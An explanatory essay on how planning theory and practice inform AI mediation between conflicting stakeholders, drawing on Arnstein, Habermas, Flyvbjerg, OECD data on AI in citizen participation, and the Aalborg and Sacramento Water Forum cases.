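# AI Mediation Between Conflicting Stakeholders: What Planning Practice Shows

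## How planners came to mediate, and what AI systems now do in their place

AI mediation in planning means using AI systems to help people with conflicting aims for a road, water supply or housing scheme reach a decision. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read, summarise and write it. They take on work that planners, hired facilitators and council staff used to do. Since the 1960s, planning researchers have studied how those people mediate and argued about whether they should.

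### A dispute over a street

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city council wants to redesign a shopping street that measures 12 metres between the kerbs. Two traffic lanes take up 6.5 metres, and a row of parked cars on each side takes up 2 metres per row. That leaves 1.5 metres, but a protected two-way cycle track needs about 3, so at least one row of parking has to go. Cyclists want the track, and shopkeepers want to keep all the parking. Disabled residents want bays at the pharmacy door, with no cycle track between the bay and the pavement, and drivers want to get through quickly. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people who can affect the decision or are affected by it, whether or not they take part. The term also covers a night cleaner who catches her bus on the street but will never come to a meeting.

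A party's position is what it demands, and its interest is the need or concern behind the demand. Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* (1981) made the distinction famous. The shopkeepers' position is "keep the parking", but their interest is in having customers and somewhere for the van to unload. A loading bay open until ten in the morning might satisfy half the shops. Identifying interests does not resolve every conflict. The street is 12 metres wide regardless of what anyone needs, and if a shop depends on passing motorists, its interest conflicts with the cyclists'.

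A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks fail, and this largely decides who has to make concessions. If the street would stay as it is, the shopkeepers and drivers already have most of what they want and can sit through a year of meetings without giving anything up. They have a reason to bargain if the council would otherwise build its own design next spring.

The council might hire a facilitator, who manages turns, time and the agenda, summarizes the discussion, and need not seek an agreement. A mediator does seek an agreement but cannot impose one. Mediators often speak with one party privately, in a caucus, where a shopkeeper may admit that he could manage without the parking if deliveries were safe. He would be unlikely to say so in front of the cyclists while he is still bargaining with them.

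Suppose the talks stall and the council asks 100 residents to rank three designs: keep all the parking, remove one row, or remove both. Forty-five rank them in that order and forty in the reverse order. The other fifteen rank removing one row first, removing both second and keeping all the parking last. If only first choices count, keeping all the parking wins with 45. But if each first place earns two points and each second place one, removing one row wins with 115 points, ahead of removing both (95) and keeping all the parking (90). An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many rankings or ratings into one result, and whoever picks the rule has some influence over that result.

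### From calculation to advocacy

Planners were technical analysts before they became mediators. Guadagnoli (2025), in *Jumping Off AI Anxiety and Enthusiasm Bandwagons*, follows the planning theorist John Friedmann in tracing the idea of scientific planning to Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), who wanted scientists and engineers to guide society because they could predict the consequences of present actions. In the twentieth century this idea became the "rational model". In *A Turning Point for Planning Theory*, the Berkeley planning scholar Innes (2013) lists its steps: set goals, generate alternatives, evaluate them, choose one, and carry it out. The planner acts as a neutral analyst, and the public advises on values and preferences. On the shopping street, an engineer would forecast the traffic delay under each design, estimate the likely injuries, and recommend the design with the best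 total. But traffic counts can't determine how many seconds of drivers' time equal one safe crossing in a wheelchair. Innes considers the model suited to cases where people have already settled their values and goals.

*Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (Davidoff, 1965) argued that the right course of action is "always a matter of choice, never of fact". Normally one city agency drew up the only plan, and the public could only accept or reject it. Paul Davidoff, who had degrees in law and planning, proposed a process modelled on the courtroom. Interest groups would produce rival plans, each with a planner who would argue for the client as a lawyer does and expose the bias in the other side's data, as in cross-examination. He expected competition to improve public agencies' work and to make critics produce better plans instead of only objecting. The public agency would still decide. Organisations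 of low-income families needed such planners most, and Davidoff recognised that somebody would have to fund them.

Davidoff's answer to unequal power is to give the weaker party its own expert, an advocate planner who takes its side. A mediator who tries to protect that party has to do so while staying neutral.

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen how little power such schemes could hand over. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as a redistribution of power to people whom politics and the economy exclude, and sorted actual programmes onto eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" residents. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can hear and speak, and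 under placation they may also advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. On the sixth rung, partnership, citizens can negotiate with those in power. On the top two, delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme.

Arnstein describes a New Haven meeting about a Model Cities grant where residents demanded to know why they had had no part in writing the proposal. The officials on stage responded by calling for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic. Arnstein acknowledged that consultation could still change a plan. In Denver, local shops overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions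 instead.

Arnstein herself listed the ladder's faults. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out the obstacles to gaining power, from officials' racism to residents' distrust and weak organisation. The first fault matters most for a mediator. The shopping street dispute is between citizens, so the council cannot use the idea of "citizen control" to decide which of them should have the kerb.

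### Reasoned agreement and its critics

A group of planning scholars took up that problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Their approach, called communicative or collaborative planning, treats planning as reasoned discussion among the affected parties. John Forester, in *Planning in the Face of Power* (1989), examined how planners steer people's attention and expectations through what they say, stress or leave out. Patsy Healey, in *Collaborative Planning* (1997), explored how groups with different ways of life could work out a shared strategy for a place. Innes studied consensus building, in which a wide range of stakeholders, with a facilitator and ground rules, look for a way forward they can agree on.

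Many of these scholars used the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) to interpret what they saw. Habermas separates strategic action, in which people try to influence others to get what they want, from communicative action, in which they coordinate by offering reasons that others are free to accept or reject. Communicative rationality is the kind of reason people use in communicative action. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that, on his account, every utterance raises three claims: that it is true, that it is right by some shared norm, and that the speaker means it. A shopkeeper who says "you can't take the parking, it will close us down" predicts a loss of trade, implies that the council ought to care about it, and presents himself as sincere, and listeners can challenge him on each point.

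For such a discussion to test arguments properly, Habermas thinks, participants must presuppose four things. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives them as follows:

- nobody who could make a relevant contribution is missing through exclusion;
- everyone has an equal voice;
- everyone is free to speak honestly, without deceiving others or themselves;
- nothing in the process coerces anyone.

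Real discussions seldom meet these conditions, and nobody can certify that one has. Habermas came to treat them as standards for finding fault, so people may regard an outcome as reasonable until they discover an obvious exclusion, a suppressed argument or a manipulation. The shopping street discussion has several faults. The night cleaner is absent, half the room stays silent because of the engineer's jargon, and the shopkeeper bluffs about his sales. The council's threat to build its own design is also a fault, since it puts pressure on people to agree. A strict follower of Habermas would have to object to the threat, but a negotiator would probably keep it because it gave the shopkeepers their reason to bargain.

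Innes answers that collaborative practice never derived from Habermas's theory. Practitioners look for workable solutions to shared problems, and successful processes need participants who pursue their own interests, not altruists. This is a fair defence of the practice. But if the parties are mostly bargaining, their agreement depends partly on what each could do without a deal, as well as on their arguments, and a facilitator cannot present it as simply the most reasonable outcome.

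Political economists focused more on power. In Innes's summary, they argued that communicative planners overestimated what talk could do against entrenched domination. Others added that consensus building would co-opt weaker groups and give the result undeserved respectability. Bent Flyvbjerg drew a similar conclusion from the Danish city of Aalborg and used it to argue against Habermas. Innes concedes that many processes described as collaborative do rely on peer pressure, or co-opt or ignore the poor.

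Agonism is the rival view. Its best-known theorist, Chantal Mouffe, holds that some political conflicts cannot end in a rational consensus, and that democracies should keep them open and have people fight them by fair rules. *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, an essay in the Portuguese magazine Electra, describes the opponent as an adversary whose ideas one attacks with vigour but whose right to defend them one never questions. People who reject the basic rules of pluralist democracy do not count as adversaries in this sense.

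The two schools may be looking at different conflicts. Mäntysalo, Mattila and Hirvola (2023) argue that communicative theory deals with clashes between stakeholders' interests, while agonistic theory deals with how dominant ways of talking about a place marginalize other ways and the identities tied to them. For example, cyclists and shopkeepers can trade loading hours for kerb space, but no trade will fix the problem if everyone in the room treats disabled residents as an "access issue" to be dealt with after the real design is done. Kühn (2020), in *Agonistic planning theory revisited*, finds that supporters of agonism are too optimistic about conflict as a productive force and leave a wide gap between their theory and planning practice.

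### Power, deliberation quality and legitimacy

These arguments suggest three separate tests for any process that claims to mediate, whoever or whatever does the mediating.

Power concerns who can change the outcome, the agenda, or what counts as fact. A vote on the final design affects only the outcome. Somebody has already decided whether closing the street to through traffic is an option, and somebody has chosen the survey that shows how customers travel. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Black representatives objected that the plan put four in the white district and two in theirs. A city official replied at length about costs per square foot and available land, and the meeting endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed within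 the budget. The residents could vote, but they relied on the official for the facts. When an AI system is involved, power also depends on who wrote its instructions, who chose its source material, and who can correct its summary.

Deliberation quality is how far a discussion meets set standards, such as giving reasons and taking counterarguments seriously. The best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues published in 2003 and which draws on Habermas. Coders read a transcript speech by speech and mark each speech that contains a demand:

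| What coders look at | Marks | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | others interrupt the speaker | the speaker can finish |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | no reason | at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | appeal to one group's interest | appeal to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | only negative remarks | an explicitly positive remark |
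| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | disrespect | explicit respect |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | the speaker ignores them | the speaker acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | the speaker holds to a position | the speaker offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

Suppose the shopkeeper says, "My customers come by car, so without parking I lose trade. The cyclists are right about the junction, so take the far row and leave mine." He earns two marks out of three for giving one complete reason, but none for its content, because he appeals to his own trade. He gets full marks for valuing the counterargument and for proposing a compromise. A disabled resident who describes how she missed a hospital appointment, and leaves listeners to draw the conclusion, may score close to nothing for justification, though the council has learned more from her. The index also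 cannot account for people who never came. AI software that rewrites everyone's remarks as courteous, well-reasoned prose could raise the scores without anyone having listened more carefully.

A decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it. Political scientists, notably Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who took part and whose views they represented, process legitimacy on whether the procedure was open and fair, and result legitimacy on whether the decision solves the problem. If a council designs the street in private and the design works, the decision has result legitimacy but lacks the other two. Satisfaction surveys are only indirect evidence of legitimacy, because they record whether participants accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to. Participants may not know what the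 process left out, and most of the street's users did not take part.

### Where AI has entered

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases of current AI use in 22 countries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, produced the study with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The foundation's own summary, published under the same title (2026), breaks the cases down by type of application.

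| Application | Cases | What it could do for the shopping street |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | 15 | sort and summarise residents' comments |
| Virtual assistance | 9 | answer questions about the plan and how to take part |
| Translation | 8 | let people read and comment in their own language |
| Facilitation | 4 | share out speaking time, look for common ground |
| Simulation | 3 | show what each design would look like |
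| Moderation | 3 | filter out spam and abuse |
| Transcription | 3 | turn spoken contributions into text |
| Participation architecture | 3 | provide a platform that maps opinions |
| Information development | 2 | draft leaflets for officials, or comments for residents |

The numbers add up to 50, so each case has one label, although the OECD notes that many tools do several jobs at once. The numbers are a rough guide to what governments try first, which is mostly reading and informing.

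Sorting comments with AI is appealing because it can save staff time. A British consultation that draws 30,000 responses occupies about 25 analysts for three months, according to the OECD. When the city of Cambridge consulted on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods in 2024, staff estimated that an AI tool had halved the time they needed to analyse written contributions. Consult, a tool from the British government's AI unit, found themes well in tests on a Scottish consultation but struggled to identify themes that were missing. On the shopping street, if three people mention the pharmacy door among 2,000 comments about parking, a summary can leave it out, and the councillors would decide without knowing that anyone had raised it.

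AI systems that inform participants include chatbots, translation tools and image generators. In 2023, Helsinki used an image generator called UrbanistAI in discussions with residents and local businesses about what to do with three central streets it was closing to cars for the summer. Systems that facilitate discussion are rarer. In 2021, the Chilean Senate gathered 514 citizens online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, and an automated facilitator called Alice divided speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to join in.

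Three other tasks are closer to what planners and advocates did, but none has its own heading in the typology. AI can draft a statement for a whole group to endorse. The OECD classifies Google DeepMind's system for this, the Habermas Machine, under facilitation. AI can also cheaply write a resident's submission, which is a small part of what Davidoff wanted advocate planners to do. Finally, it can stand in for people who are absent. The OECD treats this last use as a future possibility, in which citizens would own and configure AI agents that voice their opinions, and describes current uses of agents in participation as very limited.

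The sample is limited to cases found through desk research, and the study's chapter on the tools, the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, states that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Most adoption is ad hoc or at the pilot stage. Planners also seem cautious. *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond, Nummi and colleagues, October 2025) reports a survey of 34 urban planners in Finnish municipalities. The planners commonly used AI to summarise plan information, saw potential in it for analysing citizens' feedback, and worried about data protection, false content and handing decisions over to software.

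The OECD also does not expect AI to fix the problem Arnstein complained of, the disconnection between participation and actual decisions. Its chapter reports broad agreement among researchers that no digital tool can do this. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD's own ladder of participation has three levels: information, consultation and engagement. It leaves the final decision with elected representatives, so it has no equivalent of the top rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

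Planning cases can supply conditions that most tests of AI mediators lack. The parties have money, homes or water at stake, they know each other, they can walk out or sue, and researchers can go back years later to see whether anyone kept the agreement. Replacing a human mediator with a program doesn't change what a shopkeeper can do if talks fail or the council's control of the agenda, so findings about these should carry over fairly well to AI mediation.

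Findings about the mediator are less safe to apply to AI systems. Nearly all of them concern human mediators, whom the parties could question, come to trust or dismiss, and a shopkeeper may not confide in a program that the council pays for. The evidence also comes mostly from single cases. Communicative planners built their theory on close observation and what Innes calls stories of practice, and they have resisted writing handbooks because they regard every situation as unique. Such studies can show how a process unfolded and where it broke down, but they rarely include a comparable dispute that went ahead without a mediator, so it is hard to tell how much the mediator contributed to any success.

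## Aalborg: how business interests undid an approved city plan

In the late 1970s, planners in the Danish city of Aalborg drew up a plan to restrict private cars in the old centre and promote buses, cycling and walking. The Aalborg Project won a prize and international praise, and the city council approved it by an overwhelming majority, but almost none of the restrictions on cars survived. In *Rationality and Power* (1998), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg drew on the main actors' recollections to reconstruct what happened.

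### Who stopped the plan, and how

The city's Technical Department wrote the plan. The alderman in charge of it always came from the business-oriented Conservative party, although that was not the largest party. The main opponent was the Aalborg Chamber of Industry and Commerce, which dates from 1431. Gasper (2000), reviewing the book *Rationality and Power*, reports that owners of speciality shops in the centre dominated the Chamber's steering committee and wanted to keep selling to better-off customers who came by car. The city's only newspaper also had premises in the centre and shared the shop owners' interest in car access.

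The first conflict was over a bus terminal. According to Clegg (2008), in *Bent Flyvbjerg*, architects and the bus company had a minor disagreement about its size and location that turned bitter. There was a public hearing, and the Chamber put forward a counterplan. The counterplan was technically weak, but city politicians stopped the planners from criticising it and heavily diluted the city's own plan. A revised version won approval in 1980.

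Bargaining continued after the plan was approved. Shopkeepers got the bus terminal cut by half. The council banned banks, insurers and offices from ground floors to protect the character of the old shopping streets, and those firms, which also had a say in the Chamber, campaigned against the ban. The plan went through six rounds of changes in its first four years and eventually reached its eleventh revision. By then the mayor and several senior officials had gone to jail on bribery charges, which further hurt the plan's standing. Nobody rejected the plan as a whole, but its projects kept shrinking.

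The alderman and the Chamber often settled key matters in private, without consulting the Technical Department or the council. A councillor could vote for a measure and find out later that the alderman had bargained it away.

The Chamber and the newspaper publicly claimed that the centre depended on motorists and that its trade was in serious decline. Consumer surveys showed that motorists' purchases mattered relatively little to the city as a whole, but the newspaper reported the opposite. Spending in the centre had risen, but this came out only after the campaign had succeeded.

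The Chamber could also oppose the plan without arguing against it. At a decisive point, its chair declared the plan "dead", regardless of what the council thought. The police, allied with the Chamber, declined to enforce key parts of the plan. The council kept calling for the measures it had approved, but most never went ahead.

The planners were also at fault. The Technical Department could partly control which evidence and options reached the council, so the elected members depended on one side's information even before the Chamber stepped in. The department also failed to find allies, and year after year it offered reasons to people who did not need to listen.

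### What the city got

Clegg's summary of Flyvbjerg's findings sets the results against the aims:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Less car traffic | Up 8% |
| A connected network of cycle paths | Separate stretches that did not join up |
| Fewer traffic accidents | Deaths and injuries among cyclists up 40% |
| Less noise | Levels well above Danish and international norms |
| Cleaner air | More air pollution |

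Clegg gives the two percentages without the years or counts. If many more people took up cycling, casualties could rise by 40% without each trip becoming more dangerous. Traffic may also have been growing in other Danish cities, so comparing Aalborg with them is more informative. Gasper reports Flyvbjerg's evidence that Aalborg did worse overall than many cities without a prize-winning plan. It also did worse than it would have done with no plan, because the parts that went ahead only brought more people into the centre. The second comparison is an estimate, since nobody could observe Aalborg without the project.

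The shop owners may not have got what they needed either. Years after blocking most of the plan, the Chamber began to accept its reasoning, because traffic was congesting the centre and some of the surviving measures worked well. The Chamber's position had been to keep the cars, but its underlying interest was trade. A mediator might have helped the shop owners see the difference sooner by going through the shopper surveys with them, although they had little reason to accept mediation while they were winning. Danes still disagree about how restricting cars affects shops. Vejdirektoratet (2024), the Danish road directorate, says that some drivers may shop elsewhere if access gets harder, but calmer streets may attract more customers.

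### Flyvbjerg's argument

Flyvbjerg draws ten overlapping conclusions from the case. The ones that matter for mediation form an argument with four premises:

1. Powerful parties largely decide which claims count as knowledge and which options count as realistic.
2. The more power a party has, the less it needs to give reasons.
3. When a conflict comes into the open, power beats argument. The Technical Department lost every confrontation, and it limited the damage only when it worked as an adviser to those in charge.
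4. Rules for fair discussion govern how people argue. They do not govern what a party can do without arguing.

If all four hold, a well-run discussion would still have left the Chamber with its access to the alderman, its ally in the police, and its freedom to ignore the council, which together decided the outcome.

The argument is mainly against Habermas's idea of communicative rationality. Flyvbjerg (2000), in *Ideal Theory, Real Rationality*, points out that Habermas requires inclusion, an equal voice and honesty. Participants must also be willing to put themselves in each other's place, and differences in power must have no effect on the agreement. Flyvbjerg himself adds unlimited time as a requirement.

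In Aalborg, removing the effect of power would have meant stopping the private deals between the alderman and the Chamber and making the police enforce the council's decisions, and no chairperson can order either. Habermas accepts that discussion cannot by itself secure the conditions it needs. Flyvbjerg objects that Habermas describes the ideal but offers only more discussion as a way to get closer to it.

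Flyvbjerg prefers the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who held that power is present in all communication and studied how it worked in particular institutions, such as prisons and hospitals. Foucault wanted rules and habits that let people play "games of power" with "a minimum of domination", and did not hope to remove power from human relations. In *Planning and Foucault*, Flyvbjerg and Richardson (2002) bring this into planning theory. They argue that Habermas's focus on what should be done makes it harder for planners to understand what is actually done. In *Bringing Power to Planning Research*, Flyvbjerg (2004) turns the approach into four questions for any plan: where it is heading, who gains and loses and by which mechanisms of power, whether that is desirable, and what to do about it.

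Habermas and Foucault are closer than this contrast suggests. Flyvbjerg notes that Habermas also thinks no real conversation can reach the ideal, and that both men want to limit domination. In practice, they differ mostly in where they would have a planner look first. On the shopping street in the earlier example, a planner who followed Habermas would first check whether the night cleaner had a say in the meeting, while one who followed Foucault would first ask who enforces the parking rules and who has lunch with the head of the roads department.

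### How well the argument holds up

One case can show that a large council majority and good evidence do not guarantee that a city carries out its plan, but it cannot show how often business interests win. There are similar Danish cases. Kohl (2022) argues that Copenhagen was failing to become carbon-neutral by 2025 partly because networks of established interests had captured the climate agenda, even though the city's planners had adopted communicative methods. *Models, manipulation and the environment* examines the forecasts for a motorway crossing of the Limfjord at Aalborg. The planners assumed that traffic would grow at the same rate with or without the new road, and so left out the well-known tendency of new roads to generate traffic. These cases show that the Aalborg city plan was not unique, but they are weak evidence of how common such outcomes are, because researchers interested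 in power choose cases where they expect to find it.

Gasper also found the story perhaps too tidy and the claim that "the context of rationality is power" vague, and noted that Flyvbjerg largely ignored contemporary planning literature. Premfors (1999), in another review titled *Rationality and Power*, called the interpretation elegant but objected that the book does not analyze concrete democratic institutions and offers little guidance on how to do better. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a mediation process. If the trouble was that an alderman could make private deals, the remedy might be to require him to publish his meetings, but the book gives little help in judging whether such a rule would work.

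The first premise is also ambiguous. It may mean that powerful people decide which claims officials act on, and Aalborg supports this well. It may also mean that no truth exists apart from power, but the case does not support that. Flyvbjerg accuses the newspaper of misreporting the surveys, which assumes that they had true results to misreport. The political theorist Mark Haugaard makes a similar point in *Reflections on phronetic social science*, a published exchange with Clegg and Flyvbjerg, using a story Flyvbjerg tells about himself. In a radio debate, the Aalborg alderman for planning and environment waved a sheet of statistics and said that Flyvbjerg's numbers were wrong. Flyvbjerg sent him the raw data and asked him to point out the errors. Three weeks later the material came back with a message that the alderman's staff had found none. Haugaard takes this as a case of powerful people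 having to concede a truth against their interests. Flyvbjerg agreed that social science can be more than fashion but still denied that anyone has found universal norms.

Later events in Aalborg also weaken the third premise. The Danish edition of the book helped to prompt a new approach in the 1990s, in which interest groups and citizens' groups took part earlier and in a more structured way. The city won a European planning prize in 1995, though this proves little because the first plan had won one too. According to Polis (2009), a network of European cities, Aalborg adopted its first traffic and environmental plan for the centre in 1996. Published evidence therefore had some influence in the same city within a few years.

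Aalborg also does not show that communicative planning would have failed, because nobody brought the Chamber, the cyclists and the bus company together under agreed rules to work on a joint plan. The city held a hearing and consulted many organisations, but the important decisions came out of private talks between two parties. The case shows what can happen to a plan without a joint process.

Innes responds to the criticism that communicative planners ignore power. Following the sociologist Manuel Castells, she argues that communication is a form of power because people act on the meanings they share. If everyone in a city assumes that business needs cars, nobody has to force the council to keep the streets open to them. Planners have some of this power too, since they frame problems and set agendas. A facilitator can give everyone in a meeting an equal chance to speak and be heard, but Innes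 does not claim that this makes them equal outside it, and everyone at the table knows who could block a deal. Parties may keep suing and lobbying during the talks, which often strengthens the weaker ones.

Aalborg supports Innes on the first point, though not in a way that helps planners much. The Chamber and the newspaper were better than the Technical Department at creating shared meanings. They spread the idea that what was good for motorists was good for business and so for Aalborg, and the department answered with surveys. Innes would probably object to how the surveys were introduced, because she thinks information has most influence once all sides have discussed it enough to accept it. Shop owners would have found the survey harder to dismiss if they had helped to design it.

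Innes's account also depends on a condthat Aalborg did not meet. She writes that powerful stakeholders join talks because they cannot get what they want on their own. The Chamber could get what it wanted alone, or at least block what it did not want. Without an agreement, the streets would be full of cars, which was close to what the Chamber demanded. In the Sacramento Water Forum, by contrast, powerful parties did join the talks.

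*Communicative planning as counter-power* (2017), a Danish article, proposes that citizens who take part in planning can counter investors' short-term interests by strengthening respect for long-term solutions and the common good. On this view, authorities that treat participation as a nuisance are mistakenly turning away allies. The Technical Department lacked such allies. Clegg notes that cyclists and environmentalists had a much less active voice in city government than business did. An organised bloc of them might have made it harder for the alderman to give way.

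The article presents a theory, however, and two of its assumptions look doubtful in Aalborg. The first is that power in planning, unlike in politics, arises during the process rather than beforehand, but the Chamber had been powerful for centuries. The second is that citizens favour the long term, which is not always true. Many of them drive, and a call for public comments could have drawn more comments from motorists than from cyclists.

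### What an AI mediator would have seen

Suppose an AI mediator had worked on the Aalborg Project with access only to the submissions, speeches and draft plans. It could have noticed that the Chamber and the planners disagreed about trade, and asked both for their evidence. If it had then received the surveys, it could have told the council that the newspaper had misreported them. It could also have assessed the Chamber's counterplan, which politicians had barred the planners from criticising, provided that those politicians had not also written the mediator's instructions.

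Private deals would have left little evidence, but an AI system could compare the plan's eleven revisions with the public record and list every change that nobody had argued for in public. The list would be useful, and few council members would have had time to compile it. However, an unexplained cut might reflect a tight budget as easily as a deal with the alderman, so people could use the list only to decide what to ask.

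The mediator would have missed other moves. It would not have learned from the submissions that the police were not going to enforce the plan, unless the police mentioned it. It could not have known about options that the Technical Department never sent to the council, and it would have had to follow events for years to learn that most of the approved measures had not gone ahead. To fill these gaps, it would have needed records of officials' meetings and written commitments from whoever had to carry out the agreement, rather than more skill at reading arguments.

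An AI mediator's skill at reading arguments could even mislead it. Clegg observes that the weaker parties in Aalborg relied most on facts and reasons, while the stronger ones needed them less. A mediator that judged the parties by their submissions would probably have taken the Technical Department for the strongest party and drafted a compromise close to the department's plan. The Chamber could have let the draft go through and then asked the alderman to change it.

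## The Sacramento Water Forum: when opposed parties reached an agreement

Unlike the Aalborg Chamber, the main parties on the lower American River, which runs through Sacramento, California, needed a deal. They could block one another's projects but could not get their own built. Between 1993 and 2000, about 40 organisations, several of which had spent years suing each other, worked out a joint plan for the river and the region's water up to 2030. *The Sacramento Area Water Forum* (Connick, 2006) reconstructs the talks, relying heavily on interviews with people who ran or took part in them.

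### What each party stood to lose

In 1990, after nearly twenty years of litigation, Judge Hodge set minimum flows for the river and barred a utility from outside the region from taking water when the river fell below them. The City of Sacramento wanted to enlarge a treatment plant to draw more river water, but it dropped the project after Sacramento County and environmental groups challenged it in court. The County was also stuck. Wells were already emptying the groundwater faster than it refilled, so the County's 1993 land-use plan required new development to use river water, which the County did not have.

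| Party | What it needed | What it faced without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| City of Sacramento | a bigger plant, to use its ample river rights | more lawsuits |
| Sacramento County and developers | river water for new housing | no supply for the growth they had planned |
| Suppliers that relied on wells | a stable water table, and their independence | sinking groundwater, and rules from the state or a court |
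| Environmental groups | enough cold water for salmon and steelhead (a sea-going trout) | a separate fight over every project, with little money |
| Suppliers upstream in the foothills | a say in plans that affected them | a deal among the others |

The environmental groups hesitated most. They were used to lawsuits and worried that the talks would use up time and money better spent elsewhere. They agreed to come, but wrote to the other members that they would leave if the talks stopped being productive. They stayed, but some of the water suppliers left. A few of these had no projects to build, and three small districts left mainly because they did not want to install water meters. The suppliers that left could carry on as before without an agreement, and they found that acceptable.

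### Who set the agenda

The City and County had already tried twice to plan the region's water. The smaller suppliers rejected the first plan because they had not been involved in it, and refused to pay for the second. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint planning office and began consulting the suppliers, some of whom soon suggested including developers and environmental groups too. The office hired Susan Sherry, a professional mediator, at first only to teach negotiation. She interviewed local leaders to find out whom the decisions would affect, who could carry them out and who could block them. Sherry stayed on as facilitator, increasingly acted as a mediator, and in practice came to lead the project.

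The members sat in four blocs: business, environment, water suppliers and public interests. The foothill suppliers formed a fifth when they joined in 1995. A proposal needed three-quarters of the votes in each of the original blocs, so no single organisation had a veto. The City and County could block a proposal together because they held half the votes in the public-interest bloc. Members hardly ever voted, but they knew the rules. Sherry wanted the rules to match the balance of power in the region. She said a process could empower people's interests, but "not beyond what they are in the real world". Mediators disagree about whether they owe weaker parties more than that.

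After a year of joint study, the members chose which issues to negotiate. They left out the proposed Auburn Dam upstream, which was one of the most bitterly disputed. One environmentalist had spent much of his life fighting the dam, and another member had led a group that campaigned for it. After a four-hour session and a month of further discussion, the Forum agreed to take no position on the dam, and both sides kept fighting over it elsewhere. Agonists would approve of leaving that conflict open, though the members did so mainly to protect the rest of the talks.

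### From positions to interests

Every participant received a copy of *Getting to Yes* and training in its methods. Sherry and the staff then met each bloc privately once or twice a month. The environmental groups' opening position was that nobody should ever take more water out of the river. The suppliers and businesses wanted another 300,000 acre-feet from it every year. (An acre-foot, about 1,230 cubic metres, covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

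No compromise on the yearly amount would have satisfied both the environmental groups and the water suppliers. After several months, the environmental groups concluded that they mainly wanted to protect the fish, above all the autumn salmon run in dry years. The suppliers concluded that they needed a reliable supply at a reasonable cost, which did not have to come from the American River. This made possible a trade in which suppliers could take more water from the American River in wet years and rely more on wells, conservation or the larger Sacramento River in dry ones.

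Suppliers with old water rights still saw no reason to give up water in a drought. They began to change their minds when Adolph Moskovitz, a lawyer who represented many of them, told a Forum meeting that although the Hodge ruling did not bind them directly, they could expect courts to apply its reasoning to them later. Computer modelling then showed that in the driest years the river could not meet their projected demand for 2030 even if they left nothing for the fish. The staff also told them bluntly that the environmental groups would not support their projects if the salmon suffered. All this made the suppliers' prospects without an agreement look worse, which probably did as much to produce the deal as finding shared interests did.

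The suppliers also took a risk. In 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs Folsom Dam on the river, announced that it would release water in a pattern that suited fish. The suppliers endorsed this before any of their own projects had been approved, even though it left the environmental groups better off if the talks failed. Sherry made sure both groups understood what the suppliers were giving up.

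### Agreeing on the facts

In joint fact-finding, opposed parties choose the questions, experts and data together, so they don't each hire experts to discredit the other side's. The Forum spent its first year on this and banned negotiation during that year, so members could accept a study without conceding anything.

Biologists from state and federal agencies worked with the Forum's consultants on what the fish needed. They recommended flows that varied with the season and the amount of water available, instead of the fixed minimums in earlier rules. Hydrologists then tested this pattern against 70 years of rain and snow records. In about 40% of years, the river would fall below the levels in the Hodge ruling. In roughly half of those years, there would not be enough water to meet both the fish's needs and the suppliers' demand in 2030.

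Joint estimates also helped with water meters, which the environmental groups insisted on and many suppliers considered a waste of money. The estimates showed that meters would save more water than most other measures, but that installing them within five years would raise bills sharply. Spreading the installation over 15 or 20 years made it affordable.

Then the consultants found that the Bureau's river model, which everyone had relied on, overstated the water in the river by as much as 800,000 acre-feet a year. The planned withdrawals would therefore do more damage than anyone had thought, some of it outside the region. The environmental groups withdrew their support, and in early 1998 the parties went back to negotiating. Joint fact-finding had given them a shared set of facts, but it could not guarantee that the facts were right. It may even have delayed the discovery of the error, since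 a hostile expert would have had a reason to look for mistakes.

Some disagreements were about assumptions, so more data would not have settled them. The environmental impact report had to compare the agreement with a future without one. One version of that future assumed that every supplier would build what it liked. The environmental groups thought this unrealistic because they expected to win limits in court or from legislators, so the report also analysed a version with those limits.

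### Keeping the members on board

The representatives could not commit their organisations, because the boards had to approve any deal. In April 1995 the Forum sent the boards a list of 65 points the representatives had agreed on, and asked them to vote only on whether to continue. It did the same with a 285-page draft in January 1997. Sherry wanted public bodies in particular to go on record at each stage.

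The representatives met resistance from the people they represented. One citizens' representative faced pensioners who rejected water meters whatever he said and taxpayers who suspected the meters were a new way to charge them. Some environmentalists told their representatives that they were conceding too much.

The City could not promise compulsory water meters, because its charter banned them and a poll showed that voters would refuse to change the charter. After months of talks, the City agreed to offer meters to anyone who wanted one. The agreement also stated that the environmental groups would keep campaigning for compulsory meters, so they could sign without seeming to accept the ban.

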